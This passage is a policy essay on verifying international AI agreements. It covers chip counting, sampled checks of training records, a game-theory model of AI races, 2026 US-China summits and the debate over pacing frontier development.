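Training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies make, so inspectors have something physical to look for. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines several possible agreements and how states might check them, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics. It tries to escape the transparency–security trade-off by setting a demanding standard: one state should be able to show another that it is following the rules while both keep their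 most important secrets.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart divides the task into finding AI chips, checking how their owners use them, and judging what the resulting models can do. Finding the chips is the easiest part. Inspectors could compare manufacturers' sales records with the chips they count in data centres, and satellites could look for undeclared sites. The H100, a common Nvidia chip of 2023, needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them would be hard to hide because it would need 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes use. A site with 1,000 would need 1.4 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary office building.

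Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty forbids any training run as large as 100,000 chips working for three months. A small hidden site with 1,000 chips would take a hundred times as long to do the same work, so it would not be dangerous at first. But better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given result, in this example by a factor of three each year.

| Years after the limit begins | Time 1,000 hidden chips need to match the forbidden run |
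|---|---|
| 0 | 25 years |
| 1 | 8 years |
| 2 | 2 years 9 months |
| 3 | 11 months |
| 4 | Under 4 months |

A limit on the number of chips would therefore weaken every year even if nobody cheated, and the parties would have to keep tightening it. SALT I had a similar weakness, because it limited launchers but not warheads.

Checking how a declared data centre uses its chips is harder. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in 2023 that works roughly as follows.

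1. The chips regularly save fragments of the model they are working on, and the owner keeps a record of the training.
2. The owner gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of the record, which reveals nothing but would no longer match if anyone altered the record later.
3. Inspectors choose some parts of the record at random.
4. A sealed computer that both sides trust repeats those parts and reports only whether the results match.

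Random checks can be quite effective. If a forbidden project takes up 5 percent of the recorded work, inspectors who rerun 60 randomly chosen parts of that work have about a 95 percent chance of catching it. But they can only sample recorded work, so the method fails if chips are missing from the count. Inspectors in Iraq had that problem before 1991.

The hardest thing to verify is what a model can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. AI has no equivalent that would reveal a harmful capability before it causes harm. Research into how models work internally has not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept.

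Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post on the Amodo blog, argues that such tools would let the two countries slow down together without naively trusting each other. The joint American and Soviet measurements of nuclear tests in 1988 give these claims some support. But nobody has yet tried anything comparable on a rival's data centre, and a method that works in a laboratory would also have to work against a government trying to defeat it.

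### When knowing a rival's position is dangerous

A model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman suggests that better information can make a race more dangerous. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's project then ends in a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

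A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the team behind lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), where s is the leader's safety. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also roughly what it could then expect. It will hold back only if

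s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the level of hostility, or full safety if its lead is larger than e. With e at 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a 20 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 gives an 80 percent chance. Disaster is more likely when the race is close, and hostility raises the risk further.

If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, cutting safety improves a team's chances only a little. Both teams then settle on a safety level of 0.5. If they knew the capabilities, the average level would be about 0.33. Knowing them lowers safety when the lead is smaller than 0.25, which happens three times out of four, and raises it when the lead is larger. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later examined the question in a more general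 model and also found that the effect of information depends on the kind of race.

Information helped in the missile gap because satellites showed that the Soviet Union was far behind. Photographs of 200 Soviet launchers would have had the opposite effect. The model is a poor guide to treaties in other ways, since it leaves out agreements and assumes that a disaster would hurt everyone equally. It still suggests that inspectors should report whether a state is keeping to a limit, but not how good its AI models are. The X-ray checks at Votkinsk had much the same restriction.

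### The argument over pacing

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatories (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), including Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* endorses the request and stresses that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted to prepare for an agreement, as the Joint Chiefs did in 1963 when they asked for safeguards in case a treaty failed.

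In November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

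Sacks has reason to be suspicious, because people who warn about a technology often have something to gain, as Ovchinnikov did. Leading companies could also gain from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. But a proposal that benefits its author may still be sensible, and the waiting period would mainly delay the companies with the strongest models.

In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. A wait of 60 to 90 days could meet that condition if the American lead is much longer. It would not if the lead is only a few months and the wait applies to every new generation of models, because several waits a year could use up the whole lead unless China waited too.

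### Washington and Beijing

At the White House in September 2026, Xi Jinping urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They agreed to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

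Before the next summit, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that the United States and China would use the dialogue to share testing methods and the channel to warn each other directly of serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

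Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The promise is shallow, in the sense Downs and his colleagues use, if neither military planned to let AI start a war. It is also nearly impossible to check because an outsider cannot see whether an officer studied a decision or simply approved it. Maas's warning applies even if both sides keep the promise.

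The competition continued during the summit. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that an American rule further restricting Chinese access to AI chips took effect the same day. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. He also said that China was probably many years behind, and that it was ordering few of the chips it could still buy while it tried to build its own.

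The chip restrictions could help or hurt a future agreement. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a longer lead lets the leader be more careful, but greater hostility makes it less careful. The restrictions also encourage China to make its own chips, which inspectors would have a harder time counting because they would not appear in American manufacturers' sales records.

### Is race pressure a reason to give up?

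Many of the conditions under which earlier agreements failed are present in AI. Outsiders can't easily tell forbidden work from permitted work, as with germ weapons, and a breakthrough may come quickly. Washington and Beijing also distrust each other. *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (PBS News, 2026) describes each as seeing the other as the problem. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a state that expected permanent superiority from a few months of cheating would have an enormous G, and no realistic chance of detection would deter it. Colin Gray's followers would add that the two governments want incompatible things, and that an agreement both could sign would not matter much.

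The same race pressure can also make an agreement more valuable, because the joint gain from a deal, S, is larger if both governments think an uncontrolled race could end in disaster for both. In the earlier illustration, doubling S from 2 to 4 cut the detection chance needed to protect a deal from 78 percent to 18 percent. The superpowers signed the 1963 test ban while they were bitter enemies, and it lasted because it covered only what each could detect from outside the other's territory.

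The case for agreement is much stronger for some limits than for others.

| Possible limit | How a rival could check it | Similar earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other of serious AI incidents | Only by learning of an incident that the other side hid | Japan's refusal in 1938 to disclose its battleships |
| Keep humans in major military decisions | Hardly at all | The 1972 germ weapons ban |
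| Declare large data centres and their chips | Satellites, power use, sales records, visits | SALT I launcher counts |
| Cap the size of training runs | Chip counts and repeated samples of the work | The 150-kiloton test limit |
| Test a model for dangerous abilities before using it to build the next | Inspectors inside companies, but no agreed standard | None |

A general halt to AI development is probably unworkable for now, because it would depend on detecting small hidden projects that improve every year. A declaration of large data centres looks feasible with existing methods but would restrict little. A cap on training runs would restrict much more, and its feasibility lies between the two. It needs verification tools that researchers have described but no pair of rivals has used. The long dispute over the 150-kiloton limit suggests that, without those tools, rivals would argue for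 years about whether the cap was being kept.

Governments can develop these tools before reaching any agreement, and one country can start alone. Starting late is risky because such tools take a long time to build, as the Corona satellites did during the missile-gap scare.
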